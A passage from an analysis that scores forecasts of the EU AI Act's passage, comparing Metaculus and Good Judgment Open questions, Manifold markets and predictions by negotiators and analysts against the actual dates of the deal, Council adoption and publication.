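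If a Manifold price for the Coreper vote turns up, its meaning would depend on whether it came before or after 30 January, when Germany committed itself to supporting the Act. A price of 75% would look reasonable on 29 January, but on 31 January it would suggest that traders had missed the news or had not worked out how it affected the vote count.

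## How did other forecasters do on the same events?

No surviving question on Metaculus or Good Judgment Open matches a surviving Manifold market in both event and date, so a direct comparison is impossible. The two sites had questions about other steps in the Act's passage, and several people in or near the negotiations made their own forecasts. Most of these forecasters were right that a deal would come in time, but they did worse at predicting how long the paperwork would take afterwards.

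### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a community forecast and awards points for accuracy. Its question *Will the EU Parliament endorse a negotiating mandate for the AI Act* (2023) opened on 3 June 2023, when Parliament still had to adopt its position before the trilogue could start. The deadline was 16 June. The community forecast, from 33 forecasters, was 62%. Parliament endorsed the mandate on 14 June by what CSET (2023) called an overwhelming margin, so the forecast's Brier score is (0.62 − 1)² = 0.144.

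That score is better than the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would have received, but the forecast was cautious, and a 90% forecast would have scored 0.01. Parliament's lead committees had approved the text in May, and the deadline fell just after the June session, so the main risk was a postponement to July.

The 62% was probably typical of the short time the question was open. Metaculus also gives a "baseline score", which is averaged over that time. If the event happens, a constant forecast p scores 100 × (1 + log<sub>2</sub> p), so 50% scores 0 and 100% scores 100. The community scored 36.6, which corresponds to a steady forecast of about 64%.

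The other question had a much longer horizon. PhilippSchoenegger (2021), in *When will the EU pass the AI Act?*, asked for a date, and 55 people gave one before the Council's vote resolved the question on 21 May 2024. The community's last forecast was 30 May, nine days late. An error that small would have been remarkable in 2021, but by May 2024 the Council's vote was the only vote left.

Metaculus's spot score used forecasts from 23 December 2021, 29 months before the outcome. Those forecasts would be far more informative, but no readable copy of the question gives the date the community predicted at that point, or in 2022, June 2023 or December 2023. It is therefore unknown whether Metaculus users anticipated the timing or just followed the news.

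One expert estimate from that period survives. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) wrote that August, in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, that Parliament and the Council might need one to two years to finalise the Act. The political agreement came after 16 months and the Council's adoption after 21, both within that range. The range was wide, but the missing Metaculus forecasts from 2022 would have added much only if the crowd's range was narrower and still contained the right date.

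### The steps between the vote and publication

Good Judgment Open asked about a later step, the Act's publication in the Official Journal, and set a deadline of 25 May 2024. Its question, *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published in the…* (2023), opened on 22 December 2023, two weeks after the deal. The crowd's final forecast, from 40 forecasters, was 16% YES, and the answer was NO. The Brier score is 0.16² = 0.026, or 0.051 on the site's own scale, which adds the squared errors for both answers.

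A correct forecast had to allow for the steps after Parliament's vote on 13 March. Parliament took 42 days to accept the corrected text from the lawyer-linguists, who check that the law means the same thing in every official EU language. Adoption by the Council took another 27 days, signature 23 and publication 29. The steps took 121 days in total, but the question could resolve YES only if they were all completed within 72 days.

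Forecasters could have used two recent EU laws to see that the AI Act might miss the deadline. Parliament approved the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which regulate large online platforms, on 5 July 2022, and the Official Journal published them 99 and 114 days later. Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024, so the same intervals would have put publication between 20 June and 5 July, well past the deadline and a week or more before the actual date of 12 July. The 2022 intervals included a summer break, which was a reason to expect the AI Act to move somewhat faster, but it would have had to move much faster to meet the deadline.

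The crowd seems to have been slow to see this. Good Judgment Open lists "relative Brier scores" for its most accurate forecasters on the question. Each is the forecaster's score minus the median forecaster's, averaged over the days the question was open. The best was −0.98. Since nobody can score below zero, the median forecaster must have averaged at least 0.98 on the site's scale, or 0.49 on the ordinary one, which is about twice as bad as always saying 50%. A constant forecast of 70% YES would score 0.49, so the median forecast must have been at or above 70% for at least part of those five months.

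The final score of 0.026 therefore makes the forecasts look much better than they were. Even 16% was high for the last day, because the Council had adopted the Act only four days earlier and nobody had signed it yet. Some forecasters had probably not updated their forecasts.

Some specialists were also too optimistic about publication. In August 2023, *EU の AI 規制の進捗と今後の見通し* (2023), a Japanese-language briefing from the EU-Japan Centre for Industrial Cooperation, forecast that the Act would be published and in force by spring 2024. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), an academic paper from April, did better with a wider range of May to July. On 10 June, when little uncertainty remained, Bertuzzi (2024) predicted in *EU’s AI rulebook to be published in July, enter into force* that publication would come in the second half of July, and missed by a few days.

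### People close to the talks

Kai Zenner, the adviser to MEP Axel Voss, gave the clearest probability of anyone involved. IAPP (2023) reported that at a conference in early November 2023, he saw "a 50-50 chance" that the Act would pass before the June 2024 elections. It did pass in time if passing means adoption by the Council, which came 16 days before voting began. His forecast scores 0.25. He later put the chance on the day of the November walkout at no more than 10%, which would score at least 0.81.

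Zenner's reasons were better than his score suggests. More than 100 lines of text were still open, and he thought that missing the trilogue on 6 December would leave too little time for translation before the elections. He also described how negotiators could still reach a deal. They would agree on the main political points, then spend a few weeks on the technical details, leaving some flaws for the Commission to fix with guidance. This is close to what happened, as negotiators settled the main points in December and the technical text in January.

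Dragoș Tudorache, one of the MEPs leading the negotiations, was more optimistic. Just before the 24 October trilogue, he told Fleming-Jones (*EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues*) that one more round could bring a political agreement, perhaps in mid-November, if that week's talks went well. It did take one more round, but the agreement came about two to three weeks later than he suggested. After the October talks, Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament* reported that the next round would be on 6 December.

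Tudorache also doubted that Parliament could hold its final vote in 2023, because the lawyer-linguists might need around two months. They needed longer, and Parliament accepted their corrected text twelve weeks after Coreper approved the final version and four and a half months after the deal. Parliament held its main vote earlier only because it did not wait for them to finish.

The Spanish presidency of the Council repeatedly said it planned to reach full agreement by the end of 2023, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023). This was a target that Spain had some power to meet, since it led the talks for the Council until its term ended on 31 December. The original schedule was tighter. In July, the digital-rights group CDT (2023) listed trilogues on 18 July, 3 October and 26 October, with none in December. Spain met its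 target for a political agreement, but the full text was not ready until the new year.

The presidency's deadline probably helped to produce the deal. German Marshall Fund's *A Deal on the EU's AI Act* pointed out that there was no time for another trilogue before the end of the year, which put pressure on all sides. IAPP said failure would mean a delay of at least another year. A forecaster who treated the presidency's target as mere optimism would have missed this pressure. But people who announce a target want others to believe in it, so their confidence is weaker evidence than that of someone with no stake.

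The table compares the dated predictions with what happened. Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, made hers in European Business Review's *EU Commission expects first bloc-wide AI law to be adopted this year* (2023). She spoke only of a "result" by the end of the year if the institutions worked hard, which is a weaker claim than the headline. Axios' *EU isn't done with its AI Act yet* (2023) is from ten days after the deal.

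| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siegmann and Anderljung | August 2022 | Final text in 1–2 years | Deal after 16 months, Council adoption after 21 |
| Vestager (European Business Review) | May 2023 | Possible result by end of 2023 | Deal on 8 December |
| EU-Japan Centre for Industrial Cooperation | August 2023 | Deal in 2023; in force by spring 2024 | Deal on 8 December; in force on 1 August 2024 |
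| Tudorache (Fleming-Jones) | October 2023 | Deal possible in mid-November | Deal on 8 December |
| Reiners (GZERO Media) | Late November 2023 | Agreed text unlikely by 6 December | Deal on 8 December |
| Axios | 18 December 2023 | Final text in early February | Coreper approval on 2 February |
| Future of Privacy Forum | March 2024 | Publication in May | Publication on 12 July |
| *Taxonomy to Regulation* | April 2024 | Publication between May and July | Publication on 12 July |
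| Bertuzzi | 10 June 2024 | Publication in second half of July | Publication on 12 July |

Nick Reiners's forecast is awkward to score because he made it in ordinary language. The Eurasia Group analyst thought the November revolt made agreement by 6 December unlikely, but he still saw the political will for a compromise before the elections. The deal came two days after that date. His forecast was literally correct, but anyone who took it to mean that the December round would fail would have been badly wrong.

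### Why the platforms' scores are hard to compare

Good Judgment Open's final forecasts scored much better than Metaculus's, with a Brier score of 0.026 against 0.144. Averaging scores over the life of each question reverses the order. The median forecaster on Good Judgment Open averaged at least 0.49, while a steady 64% on the Metaculus mandate question would score about 0.13. Neither ranking is strong evidence of which site forecasts better, because one question ran for five months and the other for less than two weeks.

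Crowd size may explain some of the differences. The three questions here drew 33, 40 and 55 people, while the two Manifold side markets with known counts had 5 and 15 traders. The crowd of 40 was small for Good Judgment Open, where older questions averaged 156 forecasters, but its members made almost five forecasts each, compared with a site average of about three. More people would not necessarily have helped, because a larger crowd can share the same mistaken idea of how quickly the EU publishes its laws.

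How each site combines forecasts may matter more than how many people contribute. One extreme newcomer barely changes the median of 33 forecasts, but can move the price a long way with one bet in a small Manifold market. A median can lag after important news because some people forecast and never return, whereas a single attentive trader on Manifold can correct the price at once. Sites can reduce this lag by giving recent forecasts more weight.

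Play money and points also reward different things. Manifold traders expect to profit only when a price looks wrong, so they can ignore markets that seem about right. Metaculus and Good Judgment Open score each person's forecast, so forecasters have reason to submit one even when they agree with the crowd. Manifold traders can also stake more when they are more confident, which should help if the confident traders are well informed, but there is no evidence of whether they were in the markets on the Act.

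Good Judgment Open's staff write its questions, and they tied the one on the Act to a dated publication in the Official Journal, so its wording left little to dispute. Its background text wrongly named the European Council as Parliament's negotiating partner, but this could not affect the result. Metaculus users also propose questions, which the site reviews before they open. Even so, its question on passing the Act resolved on the day of the Council's vote, while RyanBeck and colleagues' question on foundation models resolved only on publication, seven weeks later. The wording of Manifold's side markets left much more to dispute.

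Official sources can also mislead whoever resolves a question. IAPP reported that during the talks on 6 December, the Council's own timeline page briefly announced an agreement before there was one. A market creator who relied on that page could have resolved a market two days too early, and a market with a 7 December deadline would then have resolved incorrectly.

The AI Act record is not enough to distinguish between these explanations, because no two platforms have surviving forecasts of the same event on the same date. Distinguishing between them would take many matched questions. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grantmaker, examined how accuracy varied with crowd size, subject and time horizon using 69 resolved Metaculus questions on AI progress, but it scored each forecast at the moment its question closed. That method gives Good Judgment Open a score of 0.026 on the AI Act despite five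 months of poor forecasts.
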